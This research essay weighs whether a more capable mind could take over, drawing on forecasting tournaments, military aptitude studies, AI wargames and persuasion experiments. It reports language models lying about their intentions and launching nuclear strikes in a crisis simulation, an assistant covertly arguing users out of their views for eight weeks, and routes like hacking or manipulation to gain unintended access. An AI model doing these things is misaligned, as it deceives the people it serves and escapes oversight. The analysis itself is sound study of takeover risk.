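Everyone in these studies is human, and the cleverest of them may be only slightly ahead of the rest by the standards of a superintelligence. If so, all the correlations suffer from an extreme form of range restriction. We can use the same formula to see how much that could matter. Take the lowest estimate for job performance, 0.22, and imagine a group of minds whose ability varies ten times as much as people's does. If each step up in ability brought the same gain as before, and nothing else varied more, the correlation would be

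10 × 0.22 / √(1 − 0.22² + 10² × 0.22²) ≈ 0.91.

So a weak correlation among people is compatible with ability being almost decisive between people and machines. But the calculation assumes that each further step in ability brings the same gain, and nobody has tested that beyond the human range. The assumption would fail for any job where people already perform close to the maximum, such as a cashier giving correct change.

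Grace doubts that people are so similar. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so the best player's odds against the worst are about 100,000 to 1. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is 400 to 2,800 points, according to rough guesses Grace found online. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997, which also suggests the human range is wide.

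Chess may exaggerate how much minds differ, since the best players have studied for thousands of hours and the worst have hardly played. We also can't infer from the human range, however wide it is, how far above people a machine could go. The reply that humans are too similar is therefore hard to refute, but it leaves us with little evidence about how much power a larger advantage would bring.

### A machine that inherits human culture

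Language models already learn from human writing, so the cultural account is not reassuring. It would be reassuring only if a machine were cut off from human culture, like Alice. Grace grants that AI systems are probably better placed than people to absorb what humanity knows and to coordinate with one another, though she calls this a guess.

Some knowledge isn't written down. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory owner benefits from the ideas built into the machines without having to understand them. Grace says an AI could also learn from people and use factories if people gave it the same opportunities.

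AI models can be copied, which gives them an advantage no human has. A surgeon who masters a new operation has to teach it to one group of trainees after another. Once developers have trained a model to do something, they can run thousands of copies of it. The other copies don't automatically learn what one copy learns on the job, but developers can use it to train the next version. Copying spreads a model's mistakes just as easily, and a thousand copies may have fewer ideas between them than a thousand different people.

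If human power comes from large numbers of minds that share what they learn, the machine equivalent of humanity is a large population of AIs rather than one genius. Grace similarly argues that quantity matters, because AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The cultural account is thus a good argument against expecting one somewhat superhuman machine to outdo a whole society, especially when a single project like the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people, but it gives little reassurance about a civilisation of machines.

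One speaker in the conversation that Vinding responds to suggests that a richer culture would make a takeover easier, because better tools increase the advantage of whoever is cleverest. Vinding replies that an advanced society also has more capable defenders, more technology for an attacker to master and a better understanding of the risks. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the defenders have AI tools of their own. Grace points out that an AI artist in 2022 would have been much faster than a person in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person in 2022 using an image generator.

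### Access, rights, money and trust

Knowledge alone doesn't give anyone access to institutions such as banks. The power people gain from their society varies enormously with their role, such as citizen, employee or president, and other people largely decide who gets each role. An AI would likewise need others to give it access to computers, laboratories and decision-makers. Without legal rights, it couldn't own property or enforce a contract.

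An AI might have no money of its own, because it doesn't need wages to make it work and its owners can keep whatever it earns. Grace observes that most of its discoveries would then add to the stock of knowledge everyone shares, just as most human workers sell their labour instead of building a private civilisation at home.

Trust may be the hardest for an AI to get. Employers can't yet check an AI's values reliably, so a slightly less capable person with good tools may be a better choice for a job where betrayal would be disastrous. For routine work, employers may decide the risk is worth taking.

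Companies show how much an entity can do when the law lets it own property, sign contracts and sue. They pursue goals, and they can do things that no individual could, such as building a passenger jet. Grace argues that much of the case for expecting an AI takeover would apply to companies too, yet people mostly keep them under control. One reason may be that companies are made of people, who can refuse an order or report a crime. A company staffed by copies of one AI would lack that safeguard unless the AI was willing to refuse.

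None of these barriers is absolute. Two of Bostrom's superpowers, hacking and social manipulation, are ways to get access or money that nobody meant to give. People may also hand over access willingly, since an assistant is more useful if it can send emails and make payments. Grace imagines persuasive AIs that aren't allowed to own property or vote, but with a constant risk that people will be moved by their pleas and give them power anyway.

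Suppose an AI controls some resources, and its ability makes them grow by 10% a year while everyone else's grow by 5%. If it starts with 1% of the total, it will have as much as everyone else combined in about 99 years. But if its owners take half of its gains, its resources will also grow by 5% a year, and its share will stay at 1% despite its greater ability.

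## Would a more capable mind plan and predict much better?

Strategizing, one of Bostrom's six superpowers, depends on prediction, because a planner choosing between two actions has to guess where each would lead. Ability clearly helps, since the best human forecasters can predict events months further ahead than others. But some events are impossible for anyone to predict, and in late 2026 the best AI forecasters are only about as good as the best human ones.

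### Why looking further ahead gets expensive

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that the world's unpredictability limits how intelligent anything can be. In a passage that Sotala quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Lawrence points out that nobody can simulate the world exactly, so planners have to simplify it, and each simplification introduces errors. The errors build up as a forecast reaches further ahead, until the forecast is too vague to use. Reducing the errors takes exponentially more computation.

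Errors in measurement grow in a similar way. Suppose a weather forecaster's initial error, *e*, doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *L*. The forecast then lasts

2 × log₂(*L*/*e*) days.

Measuring the weather 1,000 times more precisely divides *e* by 1,000. The error then takes about ten doublings to grow back to its original size, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 40 days. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

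Long plans in human affairs may have the same problem. Nintil's blog post *Set Sail For Fail?* discusses an imagined AI that starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing cupcakes at a puppy in a carefully heated room, which sets off a series of apparent accidents. Nintil is very sceptical that anyone could model the world accurately enough to plan this. Even Hitler's rise, which took unusual skill at oratory, could have failed at many points because of a blunder or an opponent's move.

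But a planner rarely has to foresee everything at the start. In the weather example, someone who takes new measurements every two days never has an error more than twice the size of *e*, even with ordinary instruments. A captain can cross an ocean without knowing what the wind will do in three weeks, by changing course when it shifts. Frequent correction doesn't help with irreversible decisions, such as where to build a dam. For many other plans, though, a mind that quickly noticed changes and replanned could do well without seeing far ahead. Nintil similarly concludes that an AI could be dangerous through speed and skilful planning even if long-range prediction is mostly impossible.

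Lawrence's argument also leaves open where the limit is. As Sotala replies, prediction can have limits without people being anywhere near them.

### Where people learn to predict

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came from a school of thought that tended to distrust expert intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein came from one that tended to trust it. In 2009 they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when there are stable relationships between cues people can identify and what happens next, and when people have had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

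Firefighting and medicine meet these conditions fairly well. The future prices of individual shares and long-term political events don't, because the available cues are almost no help in predicting them. In poker and warfare, the cues are good enough for skilled people to do better on average, but they can still lose through bad luck.

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to predict events up to five years away, such as whether apartheid would end without violence. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task itself was impossible. They wrote that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been girls, but that nobody can know how.

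However, how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere, and they are now among the experts with the best records. Sotala also mentions software that judges people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends do. In many other subjects, a machine might find cues that people have missed.

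Feedback is harder to improve. A machine could practise on thousands of past elections in an afternoon, but it would have to wait fifty years to learn whether its own fifty-year plans work.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won easily. It recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered questions such as whether Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time.

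The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gives and what happens. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02.

If it doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

After the first year, the researchers put the best 2% of forecasters in elite teams of 12. These 60 people were the "superforecasters". The table gives average scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The scores come from Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

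| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams without training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives a 52% chance to the outcome that occurs scores 0.46. A 65% chance scores about 0.25, and an 81% chance scores about 0.07. The superforecasters were slightly more accurate in a question's first week than untrained individuals were in its last, when much more news was available. These averages don't adjust for people choosing which questions to answer, but the superforecasters also won by a wide margin when the researchers did adjust for it.

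Sotala gives 0.07 as the superforecasters' score by the end of their second year, but this makes their progress look too dramatic because it is their average for the last week of each question. Sotala's other main figure is more useful here. Superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters predicting 100 days ahead. Slides from a talk by Tetlock, *How much better can we get*, similarly show that superforecaster teams were as accurate 400 days ahead as regular forecasters were 150 days ahead.

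If politics behaved like the weather in the earlier example, gaining an extra 200 days would take 100 doublings of precision, or measurements about 10³⁰ times better. Political uncertainty seems to grow slowly enough over a year or so for skill to make a large difference. This doesn't contradict Tetlock's earlier results, which concerned events up to five years away.

### What made the best forecasters accurate

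Mellers and colleagues studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people to find out why some people predicted better than others. The more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of reasoning, know more about politics and be more open-minded. They also spent longer on each question and updated their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in a team improved accuracy too.

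Reasoning alone would not be enough to predict well. One forecasting question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A clever forecaster who read that most members were in favour might have concluded that recognition was close. Someone more familiar with the UN would have known that permanent members of the Security Council have many ways to delay a vote.

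Sotala describes how one superforecaster, Bill Flack, handled a question about whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether anyone could still detect polonium years after a death. He then listed the ways it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned Arafat, but so might his Palestinian enemies, or someone might have contaminated the remains later to incriminate Israel. Suppose these had independent chances of 10%, 10% and 15%. The chance of at least one would be

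1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 31%.

Someone who thought only of Israel would have said 10%. This method takes general knowledge, patience and some arithmetic, and a machine could follow many such lines of inquiry at once.

Training had a modest but useful effect on forecasting accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% in tournaments over four years. A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, questions the original conclusions about both teams and training.

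We can't tell from the superforecasters' scores how much of their advantage was raw ability. The researchers chose them for their accuracy and then gave them excellent teammates, so they were "partly discovered and partly created" (Mellers et al., 2015, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*). Nearly everyone in the tournament was also above average in intelligence, and such a narrow range can hide how much ability matters, as it can with job performance.

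### AI forecasters against the best people

AI forecasting has improved quickly. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests models with questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have had access to the answers. Its "dataset" questions come from regularly updated records, such as share prices and economic statistics. Its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and are often about one-off events.

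ForecastBench counts the squared error once instead of twice, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 systems were ahead of superforecasters on dataset questions.

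These comparisons have a serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, so comparing them with newer systems requires statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the comparison, but its objection is sound.

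Another problem with market questions is that forecasters see the current market price and can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone on ForecastBench had done better than the price. Of the 527 forecasters with enough finished questions to test, 442 had done worse, and none had clearly done better after a correction for the number tested. (Without the correction, about 26 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance even if none had any skill beyond copying.) Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the price. Matching the superforecasters on these questions may therefore mean little more than being about as good as the market.

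Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus are a better test, because they include professional human forecasters answering the same questions at the same time. A team of the ten best bots plays a team of ten professionals. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. Zero means equal accuracy. These are the averages over all question types, as listed by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

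| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the professionals gave what happened a 70% chance, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.3 means they gave it about 69.8%. The difference in summer 2026 was far from significant (*p* = 0.935), but based on the *p*-value, the true gap could plausibly be about 6 points in either direction. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in spring.

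The bots' results also varied by type of question. In the spring tournament, Metaculus found that the bots beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months. They lost by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. The comparison included only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so the pattern may not last.

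The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He still thinks that their judgment is generally worse than people's, but that they make up for it by doing far more research. In half an hour, a model can do analysis that would take him a week. For one question, an AI agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that built that agent, so he isn't neutral, but his explanation fits the bots' success with numerical questions.

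The same kinds of model that beat every human group on tests of scientific knowledge have only matched the best people at forecasting. The models may still be improving and soon pull ahead, or the best people may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted about the next few months. Results so far fit both explanations, and none of these tournaments tests forecasts five years ahead.

### Do the best models also forecast and plan best?

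Metaculus gave 65 bots almost the same instructions and access to news, so they differed mainly in the model they used. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, ahead of its successor, GPT-5.2. The much older o3 was fourth, and GPT-5.2 with less time to think was ninth. The order is uncertain because most of these averages could easily be off by three or four points, and the top four were within three points of each other. At the top, forecasting skill seems only loosely related to general ability. Good forecasting tools also help, by about as much as nine months of progress in the models themselves, according to an estimate cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

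A planner has to make forecasts and then act on them, sometimes for months, without losing track of what it is doing. In early 2025, the company Andon Labs tested this by having language models run a simulated vending-machine business, in which they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. No single step was hard. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went wrong, for example because it misread a delivery schedule, and the models rarely recovered from these failures.

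Models have since become much better at long tasks, though unevenly. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps. In a test by Epoch AI and METR, models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. But models still learned little from repeated attempts at Epoch's board game, *Earthborne Rangers*.

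Feedback is one likely reason for the difference. Models can catch mistakes in a program early by running it. In a long game, a bad decision may do no visible harm until much later, and the player then has to work out which of many decisions caused it. Business and politics resemble long games more than programming in this respect.

There is a little evidence that the leaders on general benchmarks also lead on long tasks. A July 2026 list from The Aggregate Digest (2026) ranks OpenAI's Sol model first on Epoch's general index, by 161.6 to 161.0. Sol also came first on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, by 30.6% to 27.0%. This is a single case, and Sol's lead on Epoch's index was tiny, though the result agrees with Zhu's finding that scores on benchmarks made of many-step tasks mostly rise and fall with scores on other benchmarks. But a model can lead on every such test and still be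 poor at learning from its own mistakes, as long as its rivals are no better.

### Which plans leave room for improvement?

Grace thinks there is probably a lot of headroom above the best human performance, but that it varies greatly between tasks.

Some tasks have almost no headroom because people already do them nearly perfectly. No machine can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, for example. In other tasks, people have captured most of the value. Grace guesses that forks are 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one that was twice as useful. Tasks that become impossibly hard just beyond the human level, such as predicting the weather months ahead, also have little headroom.

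Grace expects much more room for improvement where people are slow or use clumsy methods. For example, a planner could organize a rescue after an earthquake better if they could read every report as it arrived. Grace also notices that her thinking about the economy relies on intuitions about flowing water, which can hardly be the best way to plan a country's budget.

Political forecasting seems to have some room for improvement over short periods and little over long ones. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, say that good judgment is most useful for events that are neither almost perfectly predictable nor almost impossible to predict. It adds little to predicting the position of a clock's hands in five hours, or which garage in Silicon Valley will produce the next great invention.

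Even there, a perfect forecaster might look only slightly better than a good one. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 80% will average a Brier score of 0.32, using the Good Judgment Project's version of the score. Someone who says 70% will average 0.34. Almost all of both scores comes from uncertainty that neither forecaster could remove. Since nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' average score comes from such uncertainty, we can't tell how close they are to the limit on accuracy. A more capable mind might also raise that limit by finding information that everyone else had missed.

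### Why a small edge can be worth a lot

A tiny improvement can be valuable in a contest, even when there is little room left to improve, because it can put you ahead of your opponent. Nintil quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's example of a shipping company whose routes are already within 1 or 2% of the best possible. Suppose it takes in $100 million a year and spends $97 million. Cutting its costs by 1.5% would raise its profit from $3 million to nearly $4.5 million, an increase of almost half, and it could use the money to undercut its rivals.

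Small edges also add up when a contest has many rounds. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each round will win a 101-round match about 66% of the time and a 1,001-round match about 90% of the time. Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It* quotes Aaron Brown, the chief risk manager of an investment firm, who says that a 10% improvement in forecasting is hard to see but, if it lasts, can separate a consistent winner from someone who keeps going broke.

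A planner can rely on a small edge only if there are many rounds and no single loss is ruinous. Someone with a 52% chance of succeeding at a coup has a 48% chance of ending up in prison, and probably won't get many more attempts.

Grace points out that if every side in a contest invests in better planning, their relative positions may not change, as when a prosecutor and a defence lawyer both hire brilliant assistants.

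## Would a more capable mind win conflicts?

Conflicts involve choosing moves, influencing people, attacking and defending computer systems, and using soldiers and weapons effectively. More capable people and machines tend to be better at these things, though the evidence for machines is patchy. They can still lose, because the other side may have more tanks or more allies.

### Do cleverer soldiers fight better?

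The US military gives all recruits a battery of mental tests and sorts them into categories by score. Category I starts at the 93rd percentile, and category IV runs from the 10th to the 30th. The law bars anyone who scores below the 10th percentile from enlisting. High scorers cost more to recruit, so in the 1980s army researchers tried to find out whether they were worth the money.

In *Assessing the Impact of Mental Category on Simulated Tank Gunnery Performance*, Graham (1989) gave 547 trainees an hour-long gunnery test in a tank simulator. Those in the top two mental categories hit 67% of their targets, and those in category IV hit 53%. The gap is about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. But mental test scores correlated with hits at only 0.31, so the higher scorer of two trainees would be the better shot about 60% of the time. Tests of spatial ability and coordination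 predicted gunnery better than the mental test did.

Graham then used the results in a model of combat. The average time to hit a target is the time to the first shot plus the time spent on further shots after a miss. It was about 24 seconds for the top gunners and 33 for category IV gunners. In a one-minute battle, 4.0 tanks with top gunners would score as many hits as 5.5 tanks with category IV gunners. At $2.5 million a tank, the army would have to spend an extra $938,000 for each tank to make up for the weaker gunners.

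Researchers at RAND studied two other army jobs. *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators* (Winkler, Fernandez and Polich, 1992) tested three-person teams on communications equipment. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) tested operators in simulated air battles. The figures below are predictions from the two studies' statistical models, as given in Jennifer Kavanagh's 2005 review for RAND.

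| Task | Category I | Category IV |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced team gets its equipment working in time | 89% | 29% |
| Newly trained team finds at least three faults | 66% | 9% |
| Enemy aircraft destroyed, out of 78 | 53 | 42 |
| Hits on the sites being defended, out of 28 | 10 | 14 |

The communications teams differ most, perhaps because finding a fault takes more reasoning than aiming a gun. Few real teams average in category I, so the top figures are partly extrapolated. In air defence, moving up one category helped at least as much as an extra year of experience. The gap between categories I and IV depends on the measure used. Category I operators destroyed about a quarter more aircraft than category IV operators, but their "battle survival" score was 68 out of 100, compared with 26.

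In *Soldier Performance Research Project*, Graham, Leet and colleagues (1989) tested soldiers in conditions closer to real combat. They formed crews from 120 tank commanders and 120 drivers, and sent them around a 15-kilometre course with opposing troops, then into a simulated battle. The commander's and driver's test scores together explained 19% of the variance in performance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.44. On the course, crews with category IV commanders performed at 67% of the level of those with commanders from the top two categories. But soldiers just above the 50th percentile did nearly as well as the best, so extra ability may have mattered less near the top.

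Results with live ammunition are less consistent. Graham describes a 1984 study in which crews in category I did about 20% better than those in category IV in the new M1 tank, and 75% better in the older M60. The researchers thought the M1's fire-control system made up for some of the weaker crews' mistakes. When the army checked results from the same range in 1985 and 1987, the link with test scores had disappeared. By then the crews knew the range and could repeat a failed attempt. Graham argues that this made the scores unreliable, and that a real battle is more like an unfamiliar range. That is plausible, but good equipment and practice might also reduce the value of ability in a battle.

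Practice helps in combat. According to Kavanagh's RAND review, pilots with 500 hours of flying experience had a 35% chance of shooting down a computerised opponent and a 14% chance of being shot down. With 4,000 hours, the chances were 49% and 3%, which raised the ratio of kills to losses from 2.5 to about 16. Kavanagh warns that most of the research in the review describes the military of the 1980s, which relied less on technology.

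### Language models in a nuclear crisis

These soldiers mostly carried out other people's plans. In Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, language models made the plans themselves, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both sides chose at the same moment from 30 options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they were about to do, and were free to lie. These are the wins and losses against other models:

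| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the oldest of the three models and the weakest on most general benchmarks, yet it won the most games, eight out of twelve. This is poor evidence that general ability doesn't matter, since a player with an even chance in each game would win at least that many about 19% of the time. More strikingly, Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 without a deadline and lost all three with one. The deadline may not fully explain this, because the two kinds of game also had different stories, but a model's skill at strategy evidently depended heavily on the situation.

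The models were capable of deception. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually went further than it had said it would. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Its opponent, Gemini, then predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to carry out its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear strike, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war.

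However, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Each used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. A country that followed advice from such models might win by Payne's scoring but still lose several cities. Strategy also includes knowing when to avoid a fight, and these models were bad at that.

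### Do better models negotiate better?

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies of European powers before the First World War. They make deals in private, then all reveal their moves at once, and they are free to break their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had 13 language models each play France in 20 games against six copies of the same small model.

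Larger models tended to do better at Diplomacy. Their scores correlated at 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. At that correlation, the higher-rated of two models would also be the better Diplomacy player about 73% of the time. But the sample was only 13 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.88. The opponents were also weak, so the scores mostly measured how well a model could exploit less capable players.

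A few sentences of advice improved the small models' play without any training. They had too often left their armies where they were, and when the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand constant attack, one model went from winning three games out of ten to winning nine.

Some strong planners were less dominant when players could negotiate. OpenAI's o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, but by only 0.65 points with it, a lead that could easily be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result for o1, an earlier OpenAI model that planned well but scored much lower once players could negotiate. Another strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, didn't get significantly worse. All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may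 be better at combining planning with negotiation.

A program can play Diplomacy well without general ability. Cicero, which Meta built for the game, reached human level in 2022 by combining a small language model with a separate planning system. According to a later analysis that Duffy and colleagues cite, it succeeded mainly because of its strategy, not its conversation.

### Faster talkers

In text conversations, AI models are now more persuasive than the best people researchers have tested them against. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a policy, then had them discuss it with a persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale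 than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate to charity. People who had just talked to a persuader could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, from a firm that used to raise money for that charity, increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence. AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

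Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to a human pace and length, AI only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying how it had beaten them. The limits reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, whether or not the claims were true. A machine that knows a lot and writes quickly can therefore be superhuman at persuasion without understanding people any better than a good debater does.

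When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating.

These people had also agreed to sit through a conversation, typically for 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's assistants covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

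The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people with a covert persuader never saw it mention basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.06 standard deviations each (0.034/0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert persuader had to be subtle and could bring up the subject only in passing.

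The comparison probably exaggerates the lasting difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. If that effect faded as much as the effects in the other experiment, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05. Covert persuasion might fade too, but an assistant that people use every day can keep persuading them. A real shift of 1 point would also be enough to win a referendum that would otherwise get 49.5% of the vote. Even so, a persuader can do little without an audience, which better arguments don't guarantee.

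### Breaking codes

An attacker can break into a computer system without persuading anyone. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Each company had discovered such weaknesses independently while testing models it hadn't released. Because the problem is mathematical, software fixes won't remove it, and users will have to switch to other methods. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards that the US government chose to withstand quantum computers.

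The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. They will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. The chief technology officer of Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

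This is a clear case of mathematical skill being used on a security problem. We can't tell whether the skill came from general ability or from targeted training, because the statement doesn't describe how the companies trained the models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. But cryptography is largely mathematics, so even if these models learned to break codes simply by becoming better at mathematics, we couldn't conclude that they had also become better at strategy or persuasion.

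Who benefits from a weakness depends on who finds it first. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government, which gave defenders time to act. A hostile government with the same model could have kept quiet and read other people's messages. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an industry letter that predicts attacks will grow in number and complexity but also says AI is helping defenders fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years".

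Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and its defenders have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. The chance that they miss at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

An attacker using the same model as the defenders may miss the same flaws they did, but an attacker with a better model might find them, and one flaw could be enough. A lead in ability could therefore matter more here than in tank gunnery, where a better gunner still has to hit each target in turn.

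### How many tanks is a clever crew worth?

Numbers can outweigh wit. The combat model that Graham used belongs to a family named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester, and the simplest version gives a rough rate of exchange between the two. Let *B* and *R* be the numbers of tanks on each side, and let *b* and *r* be how quickly each tank destroys enemy tanks. If every tank can fire at every enemy, each side's losses depend on the other side's numbers and skill:

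dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

The two sides are evenly matched when

bB² = rR².

In this equation, a side's strength is proportional to its skill and to the square of its numbers, because extra tanks both fire more shots and spread out the enemy's fire. Graham's top gunners scored 2.5 hits a minute and the category IV gunners 1.8. If each hit destroys a tank, four tanks with top gunners are an even match for 4 × √(2.5/1.8), or about 4.7, tanks with category IV gunners. Graham's figure of 5.5 was higher because it didn't allow for the enemy shooting back. A side with a tenth as many tanks as its enemy would need crews a hundred times as effective to match it.

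A good strategist can get around this. Imagine 100 tanks against 140 equally good ones. If they all meet at once, the 100 lose. But if the smaller force catches the larger one split into two groups of 70 and fights them separately, it wins the first battle with √(100² − 70²), or about 71, tanks left, and then narrowly wins the second. Numbers also count for less in a narrow mountain pass, where only a few tanks can fight at a time. So choosing where and when to fight can be worth more than better shooting, as long as the enemy doesn't notice and bring its forces together.

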